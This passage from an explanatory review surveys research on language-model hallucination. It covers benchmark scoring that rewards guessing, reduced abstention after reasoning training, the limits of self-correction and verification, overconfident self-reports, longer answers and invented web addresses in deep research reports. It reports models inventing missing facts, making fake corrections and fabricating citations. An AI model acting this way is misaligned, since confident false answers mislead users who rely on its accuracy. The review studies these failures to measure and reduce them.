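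The same calculation applies when one model reasons for longer. The next entry after the two Gemini 4 models in the hallucination ranking is a small model at 8%, so if Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon at other effort levels, its rate at those levels was at least 8%. A higher rate would not necessarily make it a worse model. If more effort raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and its hallucination rate from 4% to 10%, it would give ten more right answers per hundred questions, while its wrong answers would rise from two to four. Its net score would rise from 48 to 56. The extra effort would lower the score only if each wrong answer lost more than 5 points. GPT-5's extra effort on SimpleQA added about 9 wrong answers for two or three right ones, which improves the score only if each wrong answer loses less than about a third of a point.

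Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, so that ranking gives some credit for declining. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index, and a low hallucination rate for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This weighting can lower a very accurate model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model is right on 79% of questions, wrong on 12% and declines 9%. If it declines only 8% and gets the additional 1% right, its accuracy rises to 80%. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, and there are now fewer of those. The test's total contribution to the index falls slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00 points, although the model has become more useful. The net score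 would rise by a point.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

A model can also be too ready to answer a flawed question. *AbstentionBench* collects over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that a model should not answer outright. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, have no known answer, or depend on personal opinion. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem. A small language model judged the responses and matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

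Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, who built the benchmark, compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B, discussed earlier, and s1.1, a later version of the model that Muennighoff and colleagues used for budget forcing. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions with essential information removed, although reasoning models do best in those fields. The models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer.

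Lack of knowledge cannot explain much of this, because a question about the weight of an unspecified dog is unanswerable however much a model knows. Larger models also tend to know more, yet Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made it more accurate on questions with answers. On unanswerable questions, longer reasoning left its abstention rate about the same on one set of mathematics problems and lowered it on another. But the researchers set these lengths by interrupting the model, so it may have abstained more at short budgets partly because it had not yet reached an answer. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, which they could control only through its effort setting.

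The reasoning traces often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not, which could mean that the models recognised the problem and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models do have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. But doubt in a trace is not reliable evidence that a model has identified a question as unanswerable, because a model may express doubt about nearly everything. When the judge in *AbstentionBench* read the traces as well as the answers, it also found more apparent abstention on questions that did have answers, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

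### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning can also make a model abstain more. They used 350 short questions in seven groups of 50. Three groups asked about extremely obscure or made-up facts in geography, history and science. The other four compared real but little-known items with invented ones, using the same question templates for both. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists and had hung in local galleries, and the real research papers had fewer than 50 citations.

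The models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers, but to give false answers about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, and that the model can detect this absence. A little-known painting may have left enough for the model to recognise it, but not enough to recall the answer. The model then guesses because a guess has some chance of being right. This explanation is a plausible use of the argument about scoring, but the experiment does not test it directly.

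The contrast also explains why tests with invented items may make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that consistently says it doesn't recognize an invented painting may still make up details about a real one on which it has only partial information. In everyday use, people probably ask about obscure real things much more often than about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen found that models that abstained more on invented terms also tended to abstain more on rare real ones, but this could be true even if every model handled the real ones worse.

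Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often, especially on the obscure real items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite pattern. Fan and colleagues think that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. Their result does not contradict the drop in *AbstentionBench*, because the two tests require different abilities. A model that can detect a gap in its memory of an obscure painting may still overlook the missing information in the question about the dog. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, to abstain, whereas the two fine-tuned models in the earlier study were open models trained mainly to reach correct solutions.

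### Which kinds of training add right answers

Tülu 3 is a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can see which stages change abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested these copies, starting from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The first stage taught the model to imitate good responses, and the second trained it on preferences between pairs of responses. Both tended to improve accuracy and abstention, except on questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply in the first stage. The model abstained less after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check, mostly for mathematics and for following instructions. The pattern was similar for the 70-billion-parameter version.

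The researchers suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches a model to answer even when it should not. That fits the break-even rule, since a reward given only for correct answers sets the threshold at zero. This is still a hypothesis because they did not repeat the last stage with a reward for abstaining. Song and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, also warn that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

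Changing the reward can help in different ways. Xuan and colleagues penalized confident wrong answers, which made a model's stated confidence more informative but added few right answers. Ma and Hewitt's training on trivia questions improved recall, which did add right answers. A developer who wants fewer false answers without losing useful ones therefore needs to measure both accuracy and the answer rate after any such training.

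A simpler remedy is to tell models when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* tested this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, without refusing many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt improves the models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty, but the result does suggest that part of the problem is a default readiness to guess, which an instruction can change.

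Users rarely tell a model how harmful a wrong answer would be or how confident it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of testing with stated penalties. A made-up expansion of an acronym may do little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not quantify the differences.

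## Whether a model finds its own errors by rereading its answer

A model that guesses too readily could still catch its mistakes by reviewing each draft before it answers. Without search or documents, the information limit that Zhao and colleagues derived also applies to the review. The review can still help when the model has learned the right fact but got it wrong in the draft.

### Draft, criticise, revise

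*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure, which uses one model and three prompts. The model writes a draft, gives feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes changes, and then uses that feedback to write a new version. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat until the model finds nothing left to fix, up to a limit of four times, and the earlier versions stay in its context.

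Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 critique and revise their own answers on seven tasks, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. Its mathematics score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the mathematics answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics was over 5 points.

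None of the seven tasks tested whether a model recalled facts correctly. Anyone can find a missing concept by comparing the sentence with the list, but rereading a date doesn't show whether it is correct.

### Checking without seeing the draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a procedure for factual claims:

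1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims in it.
3. It answers these questions, in most versions without seeing the draft.
4. It uses the answers to write a corrected version.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" gives the example of a user who asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then checks the draft by answering questions such as where Clinton was born. If the draft is still in the context, the model is likely to repeat the mistake, because the draft already places Clinton in New York. If the prompt contains only the question, the model answers Chicago, which conflicts with the draft, so it leaves Clinton out of the final list. It removes Bloomberg, who was born in Boston, in the same way.

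The researchers used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023 without reasoning training, to compare several versions. The table shows the results for short biographies, where an automatic checker measured the share of facts that its sources supported.

| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check with the draft visible | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question in its own prompt, draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 |
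| Same, plus a separate step that looks for conflicts | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The full procedure cut the calculated number of false facts per biography from about 7.3 to 3.5, and the number of true ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8. Hiding the draft added 3 points and the separate comparison added almost 8, so the model also needed a prompt to act on the conflicts. Hiding the draft helped more on a set of difficult list questions, where 12% of the names were correct in the drafts, 15% after a check with the draft visible, and 22% after a check with it hidden.

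The procedure works because a model can often answer a narrow question about a fact it got wrong in a longer answer. When the model listed people born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The two figures measure different skills, since recalling where a named person was born is easier than recalling who was born in a named city. Open questions worked slightly better than yes-or-no questions, which tended to make the model agree with whatever the question stated.

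The best-performing version cut the wrong names on those lists from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but also removed more than a third of the right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own knowledge limits the improvement. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about specialised fields such as engineering, where a check from memory may confirm a wrong answer.

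### The dispute over the early gains

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) argued that several reported gains came from the way researchers had set up their tests. In two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, a program compared each answer with the reference answer and ended the revision loop as soon as they matched. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help.

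| Model and questions | First answer | Loop stops at the right answer | Two rounds without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

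The HotpotQA rows are the closest to factual recall, because the models answered from memory, but they cover only 100 questions.

A little arithmetic explains the contrast. Suppose a share c of the first answers is right. The review turns a share s of those right answers into wrong ones, and a share f of the wrong answers into right ones. The new accuracy is:

c × (1 − s) + (1 − c) × f

This is higher than c only if:

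f ÷ s > c ÷ (1 − c)

GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics questions right before review, so to raise its score, the review would have had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. A loop that stops at the right answer cannot spoil right answers, so any correction raises the score. On multiple-choice questions, even switching answers at random in such a loop would raise the score.

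Huang and colleagues also reran Self-Refine's task of writing a sentence that includes given concepts. They found that the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When they put clear instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered its score to 75.1%. In another test, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's mathematics answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in total, and got 83.0% right. A majority vote over nine responses got 88.2% right.

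The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no gain in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues tested reasoning rather than style. The damage was also smaller for a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, whose score after two rounds was within 3 points of its first score with each of three feedback prompts. With 200 questions, that difference could be due to chance. But none of these models had the training in long reasoning that later models received.

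### How often reasoning models change their first answer

Reasoning models review their work without being asked, and researchers can measure the results. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each point where a trace reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks.

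More than 90% of the reflections after a first answer confirmed the existing answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. That second figure alone is a poor measure of a model's ability to catch mistakes, because a right first answer leaves nothing to correct. The effect on the final score is more informative, and there reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points while using 17% to 48% of the tokens. So these models did not lose accuracy by reviewing their answers, as GPT-3.5 had, but they gained little for the tokens used. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

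Training on reflection can improve a model's first answers more than its corrections. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. The models that saw the most reflection scored about 4 points higher than those that saw the least. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections. Medical models may be different. *Med-REFL* (2025) reports that training on examples of reflection helped them recover from a flawed start, whereas training on reasoning alone often reinforced the first error.

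Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach a more negative conclusion in *FoE*. They tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, comparing the first full solution in each reasoning trace with the later ones and leaving out cases where both were right. A right first solution gave way to a wrong one in 13.0% to 21.2% of the remaining cases, and a wrong one to a right one in only 0.9% to 7.1%. By calculation, later solutions fixed about 8% of Qwen3-32B's wrong first solutions in mathematics.

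These percentages overstate the risk for a typical question because they exclude cases in which further work did no harm. The two papers also measure different things. Kang and colleagues compare only the first and final answers, so a wrong solution along the way doesn't count unless it becomes the final answer. Both papers found that models seldom correct a wrong first attempt. In *EDGE-GRPO* (2025), researchers made models reflect on answers that were all wrong, and most models corrected under 5% of them.

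The benefit also depends on how well the model knows the answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) grouped questions by the share of a model's sampled answers that were right. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the samples were wrong, but often made answers worse when half or more were right. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because accuracy can't fall on questions the model always gets wrong or rise on questions it always gets right. On hard questions, reflection still helped even when three-quarters of the samples were right.

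### Errors that models catch only in other people's text

A model may leave a mistake in its own answer because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same mistake in different positions. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with that statement, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

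1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's text would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, as in budget forcing, shrank the average blind spot by 89.3%.

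Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This may be why reasoning models interrupt themselves so readily.

However, planted mistakes are unusual in that the model often knows the right answer. Tsui also took mathematical and factual mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because they held a false belief that they would apply equally to anyone's text.

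### Planting and correcting errors inside the reasoning

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, followed individual claims through the traces of reasoning models. They wrote questions about the technical documents that define internet standards, so that they could check every claim. In one group of 863 questions, they planted about three false statements per question. The model gave a hallucinated answer that met their criteria for consistency on 56% of these questions, and reliably rejected the error on only 11%.

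The researchers then looked at how the models treated false statements in the traces that ended in hallucinated answers.

| What the model did with the false statement | Planted in the question | Produced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted it | 25.9% | 56.0% |
| Corrected it | 28.9% | 34.2% |
| Rejected it | 45.1% | 9.6% |

The models resisted nearly three-quarters of the planted statements but still gave false answers. They also added about five false statements of their own per trace, often to support what the question assumed, and kept more than half of them. This matches Tsui's finding that models are less critical of their own text. Since all these traces ended in false answers, the models would probably reject a larger share of both kinds of false statements across all 863 questions.

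Signs of self-checking were more common in traces that led to false answers. On questions without planted errors, these traces contained 9.3 explicit reflections on average, compared with 4.4 in traces with correct answers, and more than twice as many phrases like "but wait". They were also longer, with 53 claims instead of 37, but that explains only part of the difference. Difficult questions probably cause both the reflections and the errors, so these counts don't prove that reflection does harm. Still, frequent reflection in a trace doesn't guarantee that the answer was checked.

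Lu and colleagues also edited the traces at three points and let the models continue. The models accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed a false answer. In one case, the model accepted the correction and dropped the claim it contradicted, but other false claims remained and the answer was still wrong. Early edits had more effect than late ones. When the researchers inserted errors into traces that had led to right answers, some errors partly reached the final answer, while the models dropped others and answered almost as before.

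Gekhman and colleagues had only observed false facts in traces, so these insertions test the effect of such facts more directly. The results suggest that an answer usually depends on several claims, so correcting one leaves the others in place.

Timing mattered in a similar way when Jiang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, during its reasoning, that it had made an error early on. If the model was still on its first solution, it truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and 31.1% were refusals. That leaves about 5% for real corrections.

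### Repeated flaws and answers that depart from the reasoning

Yao and colleagues call the two behaviours that they blame for some reasoning models' loss of accuracy flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch. In their example of flaw repetition, a model asked for a line of dialogue from the series *House of the Dragon* wrote nearly the same invented sentence again and again until it ran out of room. In their example of a mismatch, a model asked who founded the jazz band the Red Hot Peppers settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace and then answered Fred Hager. (The paper lists Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

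A language model searched the wrong answers of three reasoning models for both behaviours. The figures are shares of those wrong answers.

| Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
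| Fine-tuning only (distilled) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Each kind of training is represented by only one model, so the differences may come from the models rather than the training methods. The two behaviours together account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers in every row, so most errors have some other cause. Flaw repetition can also end with no answer, which lowers accuracy but doesn't give the user a false claim.

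### Whether models know when they are wrong

A review that doesn't improve an answer could still be useful if it helped the user judge how far to trust that answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 how confident they were in their answers to five sets of questions. The models were usually overconfident, and often reported confidence above 85% in wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best calibrated overall, while o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were the worst.

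The researchers varied reasoning effort for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, more effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly, while calibration error rose much more. For questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, accuracy is zero, so calibration error equals average stated confidence. Between low and high effort, the models' confidence in these wrong answers rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

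Next, Mei and colleagues gave the trace and answer to the same model in a new session. They asked only for a confidence figure, to keep the model from switching between answers. One prompt was neutral, a second asked the model to find flaws, and a third also asked for flaws but hid the original confidence. One question was when Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. The right answer is 1969, but the model had answered 1961 with 75% confidence, mainly because Serra was then in his early twenties. On review, it noted that the trace relied on biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

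Reviews like this improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA when the prompt asked for flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. The neutral prompt could also raise confidence, so showing a model its reasoning is not enough to improve calibration.

Even the improvements may not mean the models found real flaws. Asking a model to find flaws could lower its confidence in every answer, which would make any overconfident model look better calibrated. On StrategyQA, an easier set, the third prompt slightly increased the average calibration error, as one would expect if it also lowered confidence in right answers. A better test would check whether confidence falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

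Reviewing an answer in a fresh session doesn't remove a false belief either. In a chemistry question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet assumed that the product of a reaction must keep "hexahydro" in its name, so it ruled out the right option and chose a wrong one with 90% confidence. When it reviewed the answer, it repeated the assumption and raised its confidence to 95% with each of the three prompts.

### When rereading can work

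A model can find an error by rereading its draft when the draft and the question together reveal it, as with a missing concept, a miscounted letter or contradictory dates. To catch a false claim about the world, the model usually must be able to produce the right fact when asked in another way, and must check the claim without starting from the draft.

The first condition leaves less room for improvement in strong reasoning models than in Llama 65B. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning already lets such models recall many of the stored facts that they could not produce directly. A later check can recover only the facts that reasoning missed, so the gains from Chain-of-Verification in 2023 are probably a poor guide to how much it would help a current model.

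It is easier to make the checks independent. A developer can put each check question in its own prompt and ask it as an open question that leaves out the suspected answer. Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check that applies the same principle by comparing two separate answers to the same question.

An independent check can also help when the model doesn't know the right answer, provided the model then deletes the claim or declines to answer instead of writing a replacement. Two separate guesses at the year the Halvorsen Bridge opened will often differ, and the disagreement is a reason to leave the year out. But if the model has learned a wrong year, it will probably give the same one both times, and the check will miss the error.

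In Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests on biographies, Llama 65B with Chain-of-Verification checked its answers from memory. It was more accurate than PerplexityAI, a product that searches the web, on more common facts, but less accurate on very rare ones.

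## Whether longer answers with more citations are less reliable

When Llama 65B checked its biographies from memory, they became shorter because the model deleted claims that failed the check. Search often makes answers longer, and a deep research report may contain dozens of citations, any of which can be wrong. A longer answer can contain more false claims because it makes more claims, and each claim may also become less reliable as the answer grows.

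Suppose a short answer makes 20 claims and 5% of them are false. The table compares it with two answers of 100 claims each. The last row assumes that errors occur independently.

| | 20 claims, 5% false | 100 claims, 5% false | 100 claims, 8% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| True claims | 19 | 95 | 92 |
| Chance of at least one false claim | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The greater length alone adds four false claims, and the higher error rate adds three more.

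The 8% average also understates the error rate in the added text. If the long answer begins with the same 20 claims as the short one, including the one error, the other 80 contain seven errors, a rate of nearly 9%, and 73 true claims. The longer answer is therefore more useful to someone who wants the extra detail, unless a false claim does more than about ten times as much harm as a true one does good. Someone who needed only the first 20 claims gains nothing from the other 80 and has more to check.

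### Why GPT-4o's longer answers were less accurate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how the length of an answer affects its error rate. Three of them, Zhao, Hooi and Ng, also ran the reasoning experiments described earlier. The team asked GPT-4o, without search, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts were identical except for the requested length, which ranged from 100 to 500 words.

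A program split each answer into single facts and compared them with a Wikipedia page. It then searched Google for any facts the page didn't support, and counted those still unsupported as errors. On a sample of 786 facts, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 89% of the time.

In the biographies, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. The error rate in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, while greater length alone would account for a fivefold increase. The additional 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice that of the 100-word biography.

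Part of the drop may come from the checker. Longer answers include more obscure details, which a single search is less likely to confirm even if they are true. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lack coverage of specialised subjects.

They then tested three possible causes. One was that early errors lead to later ones. The researchers made the first sentence of each biography false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. The share of supported facts fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence and rose slightly across all the text after the first. Errors also clustered only slightly. A false fact made the next one slightly more likely to be false but had no measurable effect on the facts after that.

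This seems to conflict with the reasoning traces in which the model invented more and more support for one guess. But little else in a biography depends on the exact day the actor was born, whereas in a reasoning trace the model keeps returning to the same answer. The experiment is good evidence that errors don't spread through a loosely connected list of facts, but weaker evidence about arguments in which later claims build on earlier ones.

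The second possible cause was the amount of preceding text. The model wrote a section of varying length on a person's early or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The career section stayed about 92% to 93% accurate however much text came before it.

The researchers call the third explanation facts exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then has to add less reliable details. To test this, they compared 400 words on one topic from a person's life with 400 words split equally between two topics. The share of supported facts was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Accuracy therefore depended on how much the model had to write about each topic, not on the total length.

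Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is exhaustion, meaning that the model runs out of knowledge. Their experiments support this better than their example does. When GPT-4o wrote 200 words about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it wrongly said he became chief justice of a state high court in 2009. In its 100-word version, it had given the date as February 2010, so it had not run out of knowledge on this point.

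The study covers one model from 2024 that neither reasoned at length nor searched, so its results may not apply to newer systems. If exhaustion is the cause, search should help more than longer reasoning because it gives the model new facts to write about. A model can also make more claims and get a smaller share of them wrong, as GPT-5.2 did in its legal answers on HalluHard.

### Web addresses in deep research reports

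Deep research agents can search for more facts, so they need not run out of them in the same way, but they also cite far more sources than other systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web addresses in these citations work, but not whether the pages support the claims.

Rao and colleagues compared agents with ordinary search models using DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English with reports that its developers had already collected. They analysed ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and left out the other 13 in the collection. They give a total of 53,090 web addresses, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269. The larger figure may include addresses from some of the 13 systems they left out.

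A program tried to open each address and, if that failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. The researchers classed a broken address as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as hallucinated, or invented, if it had none. The table orders the systems by how many addresses they gave per task. The last column shows that number multiplied by the share classed as invented.

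| System | Addresses per task | Broken | Classed as invented | Invented per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
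| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2 |

Rao and colleagues report that 10.7% of the agents' addresses were invented, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. These figures pool all the addresses in each group, and Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses. Weighting every system equally gives averages of 8.4% and 5.7%. Because there are only two agents and they differ so much, neither 10.7% nor 8.4% is a good guide to how a third agent would perform.

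Comparisons within each company are more informative. Of the web addresses Gemini 2.5 Pro cited, 13.3% were made up when it ran as a deep research agent, against 4.8% with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than all four of the company's search models, although it cited at least ten times as many pages. So running many rounds of search doesn't by itself cause a system to make up addresses. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while other systems may combine parts of several pages' addresses into a plausible new one. They could not confirm this because the companies don't disclose how the agents work.

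Rao and colleagues also conclude that reliability, if anything, falls as the number of citations rises. Apart from Gemini's agent, the table shows the opposite. The four models that cited the fewest pages invented a larger share of their addresses than the other five systems did. All four come from OpenAI, so the cause may be how that company's search models handled addresses rather than how many they gave. But a system that cites more pages can give readers more invented addresses even if it invents a smaller share of them. OpenAI's agent had less than half GPT-4o's rate of invention, yet it gave about four times as many invented addresses per task.

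### Broken links that the Internet Archive never saved

If a cited page has been taken down and the Wayback Machine never saved it, Rao and colleagues count its address as invented, even if the model correctly cited a real page, such as a county archive's page about the Halvorsen Bridge. They recognise in a footnote that gaps in the archive lead them to count too many addresses as invented. Yet they describe their rates as lower bounds, and argue elsewhere that such gaps can make invented addresses look stale. That cannot happen, because an address counts as stale only if the archive has a copy.

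A simple correction indicates how much this could matter. If the archive has saved a share c of the real pages that have since disappeared, then:

invented = broken − stale ÷ c

Gemini's agent cited stale addresses 5.2% of the time, and OpenAI's agent 6.6%. If the archive had saved 80% of the real pages, the corrected rates of invented addresses would be about 12% for Gemini's agent and 2% for OpenAI's. If it had saved 65%, they would be about 10.5% and zero. The gap between the agents therefore remains after the correction, unless the archive covers the pages cited by Gemini's agent much less well than those cited by OpenAI's. That is possible, because its coverage varies between websites and languages.

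The correction does not change the results for OpenAI's four search models, which had no stale addresses. Together, they gave about 110 broken addresses, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without getting them from search results.

The program may also have treated some working pages as broken. Many websites block automated visitors, so the researchers opened a sample of 600 problem addresses in an ordinary browser. Nearly all the pages that had returned error 403 (access refused) or 429 (too many requests) were online, as were about half of those that had failed to connect. The main analysis excluded the 403 errors but counted the others as broken. The program can also miss an invented address if the website returns a general page instead of an error. The published rates could therefore be too high or too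 low, so the evidence does not support calling them lower bounds.

Rao and colleagues used a second set of questions, *ExpertQA*, to compare 32 academic and professional fields. Across 168,021 web addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share that were broken ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied most across fields, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include stale links, so they don't measure how often the models made up addresses.

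These figures may not describe what the models cited. For this set, the researchers took the addresses from the search tools' records of the pages they returned, rather than from the text of the answers. A dead link in those records probably comes from an outdated search index or a website that blocks automated visitors. The differences between fields therefore reflect the web pages available in each field more than the models' tendency to make things up. GPT-5.1's average of 46.4 addresses per question also counts pages its search tool returned, and the model may have cited far fewer.

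### Invented papers in tests of newer models

Most of the systems in Rao and colleagues' main comparison came out in 2024 or early 2025, and later models may invent fewer sources. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of these findings came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews in 2023 and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fake.

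When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a citation. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about their work, interprets the results as showing that the best current models fabricate citations at a rate at or close to zero. Queen and Zou add that some models still fabricate them. They class a finding as expired when their fitted trend has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less (11% or less for an original rate of 55%), so the problem can still exist in some models after the finding has expired.

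Queen and Zou do not say in their summary of the result whether the models could search. They describe running the same setup as the original studies, and GPT-3.5 had no search in 2023, which suggests the new models had none either. If so, the improvement came from better recall or from models leaving out works they were unsure of. If the models did search, the result combines the effects of search and two or three years of other improvements, so it would not be evidence that models can recall references reliably.

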